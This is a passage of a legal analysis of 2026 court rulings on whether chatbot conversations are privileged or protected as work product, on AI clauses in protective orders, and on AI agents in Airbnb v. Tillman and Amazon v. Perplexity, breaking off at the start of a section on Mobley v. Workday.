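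## 2026: are conversations with a chatbot legally privileged?

Someone whose chats have reached the police or an opponent may still be able to argue that the law protects those chats as preparation for a legal case. Two federal judges ruled on that argument on February 10, 2026. Jed Rakoff, in New York, let prosecutors read a defendant's conversations with Claude, while Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in Michigan, refused to let an employer see how a former employee had used ChatGPT.

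### Two protections and how people lose them

Suppose a bank dismisses a cashier who thinks the real reason was her age. She hires a lawyer and emails the lawyer an account of what happened. Attorney-client privilege protects that email. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) gives the usual federal test, under which the privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that they intend to keep confidential, do keep confidential, and make for the purpose of legal advice. The bank can't demand the email, however useful it would be, but its lawyers can still question the cashier about the facts.

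She also writes a timeline of her last year at the bank to prepare for the lawsuit. The timeline is work product, because the federal civil rule, as the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes it, covers documents prepared in anticipation of litigation "by or for another party or its representative", which includes her own documents as well as her lawyer's notes. This protection is weaker than privilege. The bank can get the timeline if it has a substantial need for it and can't find the same information elsewhere without undue hardship. Lawyers' opinions and strategy get more protection than facts.

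People lose the two protections in different ways. If the cashier forwards her lawyer's advice to a friend, she normally waives the privilege, because someone who tells other people evidently doesn't need secrecy to speak frankly. If she shows the same friend her timeline, it normally remains work product. Work product protection exists to stop one side from taking the other side's preparation, so she waives it only by showing the timeline to her opponent or making it much more likely that the opponent will get it. Even if the judge thinks that typing everything into a chatbot counts as telling somebody, the cashier could therefore lose the privilege and keep the work product protection.

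A protective order, by contrast, deals with information she receives from the bank. The bank may have to give her its personnel files, and the judge can order her to show them only to people involved in the case. If she pastes the files into a chatbot, the judge has to decide whether she has broken the order.

### United States v. Heppner

A New York grand jury indicted Bradley Heppner in October 2025 for allegedly defrauding investors in GWG Holdings, where he was an executive, of more than $150 million. By then he knew he was a target of the investigation, and he had used Claude to prepare reports on what he might argue about the facts and the law, though his lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents searched his home in November and seized material including about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers argued that he had typed in things he learned from them, made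 the documents in order to talk to them, and later given them the contents.

Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors from the bench and published his reasons a week later. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Heppner was later convicted of fraud.

Rakoff's first reason was that Claude is not a lawyer. He quoted a rule from the copyright litigation against OpenAI, that a "discussion of legal issues between two non-attorneys" is not privileged. The rule is about people discussing the law without a lawyer, so applying it to these chats treats Claude as the second person.

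Rakoff then considered an objection from unnamed commentators, who say that typing into a chatbot is like using an online word processor and so isn't a communication. He answered that using a word processor is not "intrinsically privileged" either. He added that treating Claude as ordinary software would only hurt Heppner's case, because every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", a phrase he took from an essay by the law professor Ira Robbins, and no such relationship could exist between a user and Claude. Here he treats Claude as a thing, though one paragraph earlier he had treated it as a participant in a discussion.

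The first answer is correct, but it misses the useful part of the comparison, which is that a word processor neither creates nor destroys a privilege. If the cashier drafts her email in Google Docs, nobody asks whether she has a trusting relationship with Google Docs, because the relationship that matters is the one with her lawyer. Heppner said his position was similar, since he had made the documents to talk to his lawyers.

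The law can protect notes that a client makes for that purpose. Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents from such notes because Heppner "first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third-party, Claude". Whether a judge sees Claude as a tool or an interlocutor matters most here. If Claude is an interlocutor, Heppner had told somebody else first, whereas if it is a tool, he had made notes with it, and a judge would still have to decide whether they were confidential and whom they were for.

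Rakoff gives Claude a third role when he discusses whether Heppner was seeking legal advice. If Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, Rakoff wrote, it might arguably have functioned like "a highly trained professional" acting as a lawyer's agent. He was referring to *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which the federal appeals court in New York extended the privilege to clients' communications with an accountant who worked for a law firm, because he helped the lawyers understand the clients' affairs. But a lawyer's instruction would not make Claude human, licensed or capable of a trusting relationship. The suggestion makes sense only if the important relationship is between client and lawyer, and Claude merely assists with it. That is also the best argument for protecting notes that a client makes with Claude without a lawyer's instruction.

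Courts still have good reason to care whether a lawyer gave the instruction. Without a requirement like this, a suspect could research a defence privately for months and then make it all privileged by handing it to a lawyer. Courts have long refused to allow that for paper documents, and Rakoff applied the same rule, which he could have done without deciding what Claude is.

### The privacy policy

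Rakoff also found that the chats were not confidential, "not merely because" Heppner had communicated with a third-party platform but also because of Anthropic's privacy policy of February 19, 2025. As he read the policy, Anthropic collects what users type and what Claude generates, uses both to train Claude, and reserves the right to disclose them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. He also cited the remark in Judge Stein's January decision about users who voluntarily disclose their conversations.

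This is better evidence than the product's conversational form, because it concerns what a company may do with the text. The point about training is doubtful, though. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would start training on consumers' chats unless they opted out. Before then, it generally trained only on chats that users had reported or opted to share, or that its safety systems had flagged. The opinion dates Heppner's chats only to 2025, so it is unclear which practice applied to them.

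Anthropic stored the chats and reserved a right to disclose them, but many other companies that hold people's documents do the same. *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect* (Schwegmann and Barnes, 2026) argues that cloud storage and email providers have functionally identical terms, and that if such terms waived work product protection, almost nothing prepared on a computer would keep it. Schwegmann and Barnes are litigators writing about work product, which is harder to waive than privilege. But judges don't normally treat emails between lawyers and clients as losing privilege because the email provider has access to them. Under a New York statute, a privileged communication doesn't lose its protection just because people needed to deliver it can read it. That statute doesn't govern a federal prosecution, and Anthropic does more than deliver messages, but it shows that lawmakers can treat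 a provider's access differently from telling someone a secret.

### Claude's disclaimer

Rakoff thought it was harder to decide whether Heppner was seeking legal advice. Because no lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, Rakoff reasoned that the question was whether Heppner intended to get legal advice from Claude itself. He found that Claude "disclaims providing legal advice", based on its answer to a question from prosecutors. Claude had replied that it was not a lawyer and could not provide "formal legal advice or recommendations", and had recommended consulting a lawyer.

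Claude's answer when prosecutors asked about its role is weak evidence of Heppner's intentions, because he hadn't asked the question and nothing in the opinion shows whether he ever saw a similar warning. The documents would be better evidence. His lawyer described them as outlining defence strategy, so Heppner evidently got something that resembled legal advice. In *Nippon Life*, an insurer is suing OpenAI on the theory that ChatGPT gives such advice.

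The disclaimer probably made no difference. Rakoff had already written that the fact that Claude is not a lawyer "alone disposes of" the claim of privilege, and that fact would have been the same if Claude had claimed to be one.

### Work product without a theory of Claude

The second half of the opinion hardly depends on what Claude is, and would have come out the same way if Heppner had written the same documents by hand. Rakoff read his appeals court's decisions as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents, and they conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it. Rakoff denied protection on that basis.

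Other judges of the same court had read the work-product doctrine more broadly. In *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a magistrate judge let a plaintiff withhold material she had prepared for her lawsuit, without requiring her to show that a lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff openly disagreed with that ruling. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points to another, *Felder v. Warner Bros. Discovery* (2025), a civil case in which a magistrate judge reached the opposite conclusion to Rakoff's. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls the work-product ruling in *Heppner* surprising.

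Heppner also cited a rule of criminal procedure that exempts a defendant's own case documents from the pretrial exchange of evidence. The rule did not help him, because the FBI had seized the documents under a warrant and nobody had asked him to hand them over. If the agents had missed his laptop, he could probably have relied on the rule.

### Critics and defenders

Critics of the ruling include the Harvard Law Review and two commentators, Curl and Kshirsagar, who use the example of a translator. The example works best against a footnote in which Rakoff wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed was privileged, he lost the privilege by typing it in, because "Claude and Anthropic" were outsiders like any others. Read literally, the footnote means that a client who knows little English would lose the privilege in a lawyer's letter by pasting it into Claude for translation.

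The *Kovel* court thought that a client who brings an interpreter to the meeting should not lose the privilege. That interpreter might be a cousin with no licence and no professional duty of secrecy. It would be strange if the client lost the privilege by using the software instead.

However, the example is less helpful to Heppner himself. The same appeals court later held, in *United States v. Ackert* (1999), that the exception did not cover an investment banker who had given a company's lawyer information the company did not have. A translator only passes on what the client means. Heppner seems to have used Claude to develop arguments, which is closer to what the banker did. So the footnote is too broad, but a judge who rejected it could still have ruled against Heppner.

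Robbins's essay, *Against an AI Privilege*, appeared three months before the ruling, and its title describes a different question, whether there should be a privilege for AI conversations at all. The argument Rakoff borrowed is a good answer to that question. Lawyers owe duties to their clients and can lose their licences, and in exchange the law lets them keep secrets that a court would otherwise want to hear. A chatbot offers nothing comparable. But the argument goes too far as a statement about every privilege, since American law also protects some secrets, such as how a person voted, that don't involve a relationship with anyone.

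An article from the New York bar defends the result by calling AI an interlocutor. That fairly describes how Heppner used Claude. Unlike a word processor, Claude contributes ideas, so a document full of its suggestions is more than a client's notes. But this doesn't mean the user has told anyone a secret. Only Anthropic's staff could learn it, and whether they could depends on how the conversation is stored and who can access it.

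### Warner v. Gilbarco

Sohyon Warner sued her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination, and by late 2025 she was representing herself. Gilbarco asked the court to make her produce "all documents and information concerning her use of third-party AI tools" in the lawsuit. Patti (2026) denied the request in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The first reason was that it was late. The discovery deadline was December 5, and Gilbarco filed on December 23 without explaining the delay.

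Patti also gave several fallback reasons. The material was prepared for litigation, it was barely relevant, if at all, and Warner could claim work product protection without a lawyer. Gilbarco argued that she had waived the protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that waiver requires disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one, and added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", though they may have administrators in the background.

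That sentence is the opposite of Rakoff's picture, but Patti could have reached the same result without it. Even if ChatGPT were a person, it would not be Gilbarco or anyone likely to pass Warner's drafts to Gilbarco. In the remark about administrators, Patti also brushes aside the fact that a company can read the text. That fact would matter most to a claim of attorney-client privilege, but Patti did not have to rule on such a claim because work product protection was enough.

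The request itself seems to have bothered Patti. Gilbarco had questioned Warner about AI at length in her deposition without finding any sign that she had uploaded confidential documents, and Patti wrote that its "preoccupation" with the subject "needs to abate". Patti denied Gilbarco access to Warner's thought processes, and in the same order let Gilbarco protect its own by withholding two reports on its internal investigations from her.

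### Morgan v. V2X

Archie Morgan, a manager, sued V2X for racial discrimination and retaliation after it dismissed him. He had no lawyer, and both sides were using AI. V2X wanted to know which tool he used so it could check whether its confidential documents were safe. Morgan replied that his choice of tool was protected as work product.

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a magistrate judge in Colorado, held that Morgan, who represented himself, could claim work product protection for his use of AI. She gave two reasons why *Heppner* did not apply. First, *Heppner* was a criminal case, whereas the civil rule protects a party's work as well as a lawyer's. Second, there was a gap between Heppner and his lawyers that could not exist in Morgan's case, because a self-represented litigant "is simultaneously the party and the advocate".

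She also rejected the idea that users give up all privacy because the provider collects their data. She wrote that nearly all electronic communication passes through somebody else's systems, and drew on *Warshak* and *Carpenter* while acknowledging that they concern a different area of law. She then argued that chatbot conversations may deserve more privacy protection than email. A search engine "passively returns results", but companies design chatbots to engage people. The products "simulate empathy, foster trust", and invite users to reveal sensitive things. It was therefore "entirely reasonable" for users to expect some privacy, even if they understand that a company is storing the conversation.

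Dominguez Braswell and Rakoff both treat the chatbot as something like a person in a conversation, but they draw opposite conclusions. Rakoff considers what Heppner typed to have been told to a third party, while Dominguez Braswell thinks people confide in a chatbot because it acts like a person. Their disagreement is a good reason to doubt that calling a chatbot a conversation partner settles anything about confidentiality.

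Her argument explains why people expect privacy better than it shows that the expectation is reasonable. Someone who confides in a swindler also expects discretion. She cites research by King and colleagues that people share personal information with chatbots "often without appreciating" what happens to it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that users understand that a company keeps their data. The research would support requiring companies to warn people more clearly, or having courts protect people from their mistakes. The comparison with email is stronger because it does not require anyone to have been fooled.

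The contrast with search engines did not decide the case either. Dominguez Braswell held that, "in any event", waiving work-product protection requires disclosing the material to an adversary or making it substantially more likely that one will get it. She thought an adversary was very unlikely to get it without a court order.

She cited *Warner* for this, but changed it slightly. In Patti's order, the remark about tools comes after the rule on adversaries, as an additional point that he could have left out. In her summary seven weeks later, it became the reason for the ruling. She wrote that Patti found no waiver *because* the programs are tools and not persons, and that the disclosure is "therefore" (her word, not his) not to an adversary.

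### The protective-order clause

Dominguez Braswell ruled partly against Morgan, giving him ten days to name any AI platform he had used for V2X's confidential information. She could not see how the name of a tool would reveal his strategy, and he appeared to have already entered some of the information into one.

She also amended the protective order. V2X's proposed wording seemed to her to fit its own contracts with AI companies, and Morgan's would have allowed too much. She wrote a clause under which nobody may enter confidential information into a "modern artificial intelligence platform" unless the provider's contract meets these conditions:

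- It forbids the provider to store or use inputs to train or improve its model.
- It forbids the provider to disclose inputs to anyone else, except where the service can't run otherwise, and any such third party must accept equally strict duties.
- It lets the user have the confidential information removed or deleted on request.

A party who uses such a tool must keep written proof of these terms.

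The clause is more careful than anything in the rulings about what a chatbot is. It depends on what the provider may do with the text, not on whether the software has a pleasant manner or counts as a third party, so it would apply differently to two accounts for the same model if their contracts differed.

It is also expensive to comply with. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that it would bar most, if not all, free or cheap mainstream tools, and that the business accounts that satisfy it may be available only to organisations or cost more than a self-represented litigant is likely to pay. In a footnote she asked how such people will keep up as large law firms spend heavily on AI. As partial answers, she said that Morgan could still use AI for anything that did not involve confidential information, and that the parties should not mark too many documents confidential. V2X held most of the records,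 so by marking too many of them confidential it could limit how much of the case Morgan could analyse with AI.

Someone in Morgan's position could download an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to run, and use it on a home computer, so that no company receives the documents. The clause doesn't clearly allow this, because it requires a contract with "the AI provider", and nobody fills that role when the model runs at home. A judge would presumably accept this, since it avoids all the risks she listed, but a cautious litigant would want the order to mention it.

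Courts have gone further since. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) reports an order that bars the use of open-loop AI tools with any discovery material in the case, confidential or not. Open-loop tools are roughly those outside a closed, secured system. Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells litigation software and has a commercial interest in the distinction. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a magistrate judge enforced an AI clause against a litigant who had given an AI agent access to files on his own drive.

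### Two state courts in June

Two state trial judges took up the question within a day of each other. *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* came before Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court, which hears large commercial cases. Kris Tate, who is not a lawyer, had used ChatGPT to think through a business dispute that led to litigation, and his company withheld the conversations. Dorfman read them privately and ruled on June 3 that the company could keep withholding most of them.

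Texas defines work product to include material prepared "by or for a party", and Dorfman found that the conversations plainly fitted that definition. He followed *Warner* and *Morgan* on waiver. Among the federal decisions, only *Heppner* is narrower, although Schwegmann and Barnes present Texas as reaching further than the federal courts in general. The federal civil rule uses nearly the same words as the Texas one, and the magistrate judges in Michigan and Colorado had read it the same way. Rakoff wasn't applying that rule because *Heppner* was a criminal case.

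The ruling in *Tate* adds something because the client had lawyers but used a chatbot himself. It shows that the gap between Heppner and his lawyers can also exist in ordinary civil litigation, though Lee and colleagues, of the law firm Jones Walker, say it does not. Dorfman still protected the conversations, so one of the two distinctions in *Morgan* is not essential to the result. The other, between criminal and civil rules, remains.

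But Dorfman also ordered the company to produce pages that were not really work product, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner, and to disclose all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT, including material covered by the protective order. He did not decide whether sharing that material had broken the order. Schwegmann and Barnes stress that the ruling is a minute entry, a short note of the court's view that either side can ask him to revisit, so it is weaker authority than a full opinion.

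The other ruling came from Rhonda Fischer of the New York Supreme Court in Nassau County, a trial court despite its name. John Recchio was defending himself in a dispute over a lending company. His opponents subpoenaed OpenAI, rather than Recchio, for every prompt, upload and answer he had used to write his filings, and every chat that mentioned them, the company or the case. They cited *Heppner*. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, quoted two passages from *Morgan*, called its reasoning persuasive, and quashed the subpoena.

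Her opinion shows that a comparison can spread from one court to another with little analysis. New York protects only material that someone prepared *solely* for litigation, and the person claiming the protection has to prove it. Fischer stated both rules but did not discuss whether Recchio's chats met them. The passages she adopted were about a federal rule that doesn't apply in her court. She also did not mention the Stored Communications Act, which might have barred OpenAI from answering the subpoena whatever the chats contained. The result is probably right, because a demand for everything Recchio had typed about the case was bound to cover his preparation for it.

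But she warned Recchio that his use of ChatGPT was frustrating the litigation, and referred him to New York's new court rules on AI.

Lee and colleagues count four civil decisions on the users' side and call *Heppner* the lone outlier. They also attribute to Fischer the sentence about a reasonable expectation of privacy, which she was quoting from *Morgan*. The four decisions are not independent, because *Morgan* relied partly on *Warner*, Dorfman followed both, and Fischer adopted *Morgan*. *Warner* was decided before Rakoff published his reasons, so it could not have rejected them. But the rule that only disclosure to an adversary waives work product is much older than these cases, and it is a sound basis for all four results.

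### Lawyers' prompts

Judges had fewer doubts when lawyers wrote the prompts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books. Before suing, their lawyers asked ChatGPT about the books, and they attached some of its answers to the complaint. OpenAI wanted the rest, including any attempts that had failed to produce useful evidence. In June 2024, a magistrate judge in California ordered the lawyers to hand over this material. The judge treated it mainly as facts and held that the lawyers had waived protection by using some of it.

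In August the district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, overruled that part of the order. She reasoned that lawyers had composed the prompts, which showed their thinking about how to question ChatGPT. The authors had to disclose only what had produced the answers they used in the complaint. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) cites a 2025 ruling in a suit against Anthropic that similarly protected prompts lawyers had written to investigate the product, along with the answers.

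In both cases the lawyers had typed their questions into a product owned by the company they were suing or about to sue. If typing something into a chatbot counts as telling its provider, these lawyers had disclosed their strategy to their opponents, which is the one kind of disclosure that clearly waives work-product protection. The more sensible view is that no one at OpenAI was reading the questions as they arrived, and a company does not learn what is in its opponent's drafts just by storing them on a server. This reasoning is stronger still for ordinary users, because their opponents don't own the server.

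Companies that sue over AI may also have to disclose their own use of it. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge in California ordered Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to produce some information about how they use AI, but found broader requests irrelevant or barred by work product protection.

### An expert's prompts

Expert witnesses are in a different position, because the other side is entitled to test how they reached their opinions. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, had a very large number of company documents to go through. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes how her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used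 OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter them. Oreskes testified that she had used "AI as a sieve" to find documents that could be relevant to a question.

In May 2026, at Shell's request, magistrate judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to hand over any prompts that Oreskes or her team had used in producing her report. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable* (2026) quotes him as saying that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery". He considered the way Oreskes narrowed the documents to a workable set part of her methodology. The foundation objected that the one precedent he cited concerned the discovery of facts, not of experts' work.

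In November the district judge, Vernon Oliver, upheld the order and added a second reason. Federal rules require an expert's report to disclose the basis for each opinion, and in his view that includes the prompts that determined which documents the expert read. The foundation has until December 18 to comply.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) observed that the May order treated the prompts as methodology, not as the equivalent of keyword searches or messages to a research assistant. The firm warned that any AI-assisted step in preparing a report might now be open to disclosure. Farrish's reasoning was narrower because he relied on the facts of the case, in which the prompts determined what the expert would see. A prompt to make a sentence clearer would not have that effect.

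The result also doesn't depend on whether we think of GPT-4o as an assistant or a tool. If Oreskes used a tool to filter documents, Shell needs to know the filter's criteria. If a student had picked out the documents by following written instructions, Shell would have much the same reason to ask for those instructions. The distinction might matter more where a person could explain afterwards what they had left out and why. A model's account of its own selection would be unreliable, so the original prompts are more important.

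They may also be incomplete. The foundation told Shell in 2025 that nobody had stored the prompts the team tried while experimenting. At that time, the parties' agreement on expert materials did not mention AI. A full set of prompts would show what the team was looking for, though Shell still could not repeat the selection exactly, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

### Britain and "the public domain"

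British judges have made a stronger claim about confidentiality than any American judges have. In a 2026 decision about immigration lawyers and false citations, the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, said that putting client letters or Home Office decisions into an "open source" AI tool such as ChatGPT places them on the internet in the public domain. It said a lawyer who does this breaches the client's confidentiality and waives privilege. It contrasted ChatGPT with closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot. The case concerned the lawyers' conduct, and nobody was trying to obtain the documents, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether they were still privileged.

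The idea comes from guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in December 2023 and since revised. It advises them to treat anything they enter into a public chatbot as "being published to all the world". The stated reason is that chatbots remember what users type and can use it to answer other people's questions.

OpenAI ordinarily stores a ChatGPT conversation under the user's account, where other users cannot search for it. Staff access, court orders and model training put a client's secrets at risk, but none of them amounts to publication.

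Chats have sometimes become public in other ways. In March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. In the summer of 2025, conversations that users had shared by link and marked as discoverable appeared in Google's search results. OpenAI then withdrew the discoverability option.

The guidance is sound as advice, because a judge who treats every chatbot as a public noticeboard will never leak a draft ruling and loses little by the caution. The tribunal turned that advice into a statement of fact and attached a legal consequence to it, which could fall on a client who did nothing wrong but whose lawyer pasted a letter into the wrong chatbot. English law is normally less strict. In *Gotha City v Sotheby's* (1998), the Court of Appeal accepted that a person can show a privileged document to an outsider in confidence and keep the privilege against everybody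 else. A court applying that principle to ChatGPT would have to look at what OpenAI promises to do with the text, much as Dominguez Braswell did when she wrote her clause.

The tribunal's labels are also unreliable. ChatGPT is not open source, because its makers do not publish its code. Both ChatGPT and Copilot come in consumer and business versions with different terms. A lawyer who followed the wording literally would avoid an open-source model running on the firm's own computers, even though client letters would never leave the firm, and might feel safe pasting those letters into a free Copilot account.

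## 2026: the first rulings on AI agents

The litigants in the privilege cases decided what to type or paste into a chatbot. An AI agent can open files on its own once someone gives it permission, so its user may not know which documents it has read. On December 2, 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas had to decide whether a man had "submitted" documents to an AI tool by giving an agent access to the folder where he kept them.

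### Airbnb v. Tillman

Airbnb is in a trademark dispute with Alan Tillman, who is representing himself. The parties adapted the AI clause in their protective order from a form that the Kansas court had revised at the end of 2025. Robinson compares the two versions. Under the form, anyone who submitted confidential information to an AI tool had to ensure that they could delete it when the case ended, that no unauthorised person could see it, and that the tool's environment was secure. Under the parties' version, someone who "intends to submit" such information must "first certify in writing" each of these safeguards to the other side.

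Airbnb then gave Tillman marketing data, settlement agreements and a report by one of its experts. In April its lawyers reminded him of the steps he had to take before "uploading" any of this to an AI tool, and he promised to comply. At his deposition in July he testified that he had used ChatGPT to help draft nearly every document in the case, but that "nothing has been uploaded", because the files were on his own hard drive. In August he explained that he used Codex, an OpenAI agent that can work with files on a user's computer. He had given it access to the folder containing all his case materials, including every file Airbnb had marked confidential. He also conceded that AI had examined the expert's report.

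Tillman seems to have pictured an upload as something a person does, like dragging a file into a chat window. But the models behind Codex normally run on OpenAI's computers, so the software on the user's machine has to send them a report's text before they can analyse it. The file stayed on Tillman's drive, but its contents very probably went to OpenAI. Codex may not have sent the contents of files it never opened.

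Judge Jennifer Wieland treated all the files Codex could access as submitted, whether or not it had opened them. At a conference in September, she said she could not believe, "under any read of the English language", that giving Codex access to all the documents was not submitting them. In December she held that Tillman had violated the order by giving that access without first certifying the safeguards. He had asked her to rewrite the clause so that a document would count as submitted when an AI program intentionally selected, retrieved, indexed or reviewed it. She thought this unnecessary and noted that his definition would still cover what he had done.

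Her broad reading makes sense for a clause that requires a certificate in advance. Nobody who gives an agent access to a folder can know which files it will open, so a duty that began only when it opened one would come too late. But her reading is too broad as a general definition of "submit", because it would also cover giving access to a model running entirely on Tillman's machine, even though no outsider would receive anything. Some protective orders avoid the dispute over "submit" by forbidding parties to let a public AI platform reach confidential material through plug-ins or automated workflows.

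Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using any AI-enabled program to access or review Airbnb's confidential material. She ordered him to move those files where his AI tools could not access them, with deadlines between December 9 and December 31, and to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had drafted with it. The ban may be hard to obey fully, since ordinary word processors and PDF readers now have AI features. Either side can still object to the district judge.

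Tillman also had trouble with the certificate, which required him to certify that he "can delete all Confidential Information from the AI tool". He told Airbnb that he could erase his folder and the output saved on his computer, but could not vouch for what the provider's storage and backup systems kept. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could, and a scrupulous user of any online service might never be able to sign such a certificate. A lawyer at a large firm would have the same problem, but would probably sign on the strength of a contract in which the provider promises deletion. The clause in *Morgan* is better on this point because it requires that contract and proof of its terms, which a user can check. Tillman's account was at least at the Business level throughout the case, so he might have met a requirement like that if he had looked into it first.

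### Amazon v. Perplexity

Tillman was at least entitled to have the files that his agent read. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose optional Assistant can shop for people in their own Amazon accounts. Amazon does not want the Assistant there and told Perplexity so before Comet's release. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (a label that browsers send to websites) that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

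Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The federal act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The shoppers had given the Assistant permission but Amazon had refused it, so the court had to decide whose permission counted.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, sided with Amazon, though she found the question close. Search Engine Journal quotes her finding that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues, barring Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she also told Perplexity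 to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures had gathered data from Facebook accounts with the users' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit compared the company to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let him in even though his friend gave him permission.

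The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). It heard the appeal in June. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity the key, and Perplexity then goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker, also on the panel, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

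On August 4 the panel set the injunction aside without answering Hinderaker's question or choosing between the parties' analogies. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that Perplexity had compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon had replied that Perplexity itself says the Assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper.

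The judges looked at which computers communicate with which. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon, as any browser does. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The panel decided that the user, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

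The Assistant itself could not be the intruder either, because the panel considered it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). This claim is narrower than Judge Patti's similar "tools, not persons" in *Warner*. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the panel read that word as covering people and organisations. EFF, a digital-rights group whose brief the court relied on for its account of the system, notes that this made the AI's intent irrelevant.

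Calling the Assistant a tool could not settle the case, because tools can be used to break in. The judges also had to decide whose tool it was. Amazon challenged this part of the ruling in its petition for a rehearing before eleven judges, described in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A user may type only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then directs the Assistant to enter Amazon, present the user's stored password and click through the secured pages. Amazon argues that this user never chose to visit its site.

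This is a good argument about vague requests, although the shopper asked for a purchase and stored a password for it. The argument is weak when the shopper names Amazon. The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request on September 10, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### Where the software runs

The panel's test may not last, because many agents work differently from Comet. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses its own virtual computer on the provider's side. The provider's machine therefore contacts the shop. That provider might have accessed the shop's computers while Comet's would not have, even if users of both agents typed the same request and received the same paper towels. The judges left open whether, on different facts,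 a provider's control over an agent could count as entry. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, already recommends that companies avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. An anti-hacking law may therefore influence where companies run their software.

Wu would replace this test with a presumption that the provider has its user's authorisation as long as the agent is doing the user's task. The provider would lose that authorisation by using the session for its own purposes. The idea comes from *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English case about a servant driving his master's cart. A master is liable for an accident the servant causes on the master's business, but not for one the servant causes while on "a frolic of his own".

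This is a better test because its result wouldn't change if a company moved its software to another machine. It is also harder to apply. The website can't see what the user asked for, and an errand can serve both the user and the provider, for example if the agent picks the shop that pays its provider a commission. The test also works poorly for prompt injection, in which someone hides text on a web page that causes a model to follow a stranger's instructions, because the agent is then doing neither the user's errand nor the provider's.

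The ruling may protect shoppers less than it appears to. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the act could make users criminally liable for helping Perplexity, and they applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. But they noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In a comment under McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where users stand if Perplexity is not liable. Amazon could close their accounts, and perhaps sue them. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed any account for using the Assistant.

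The panel also wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law, which compensates people for wrongs such as negligence.

### The agent in Mobley v. Workday

Workday, which sells hiring software, also argued in *Mobley v. Workday* that it had only supplied a tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. He alleges that he applied for between 80 and 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that many of the applications included a Workday-branded assessment or personality test (Tippett 2026, *The HR Software Loophole*). He says that every employer rejected him, in one case at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

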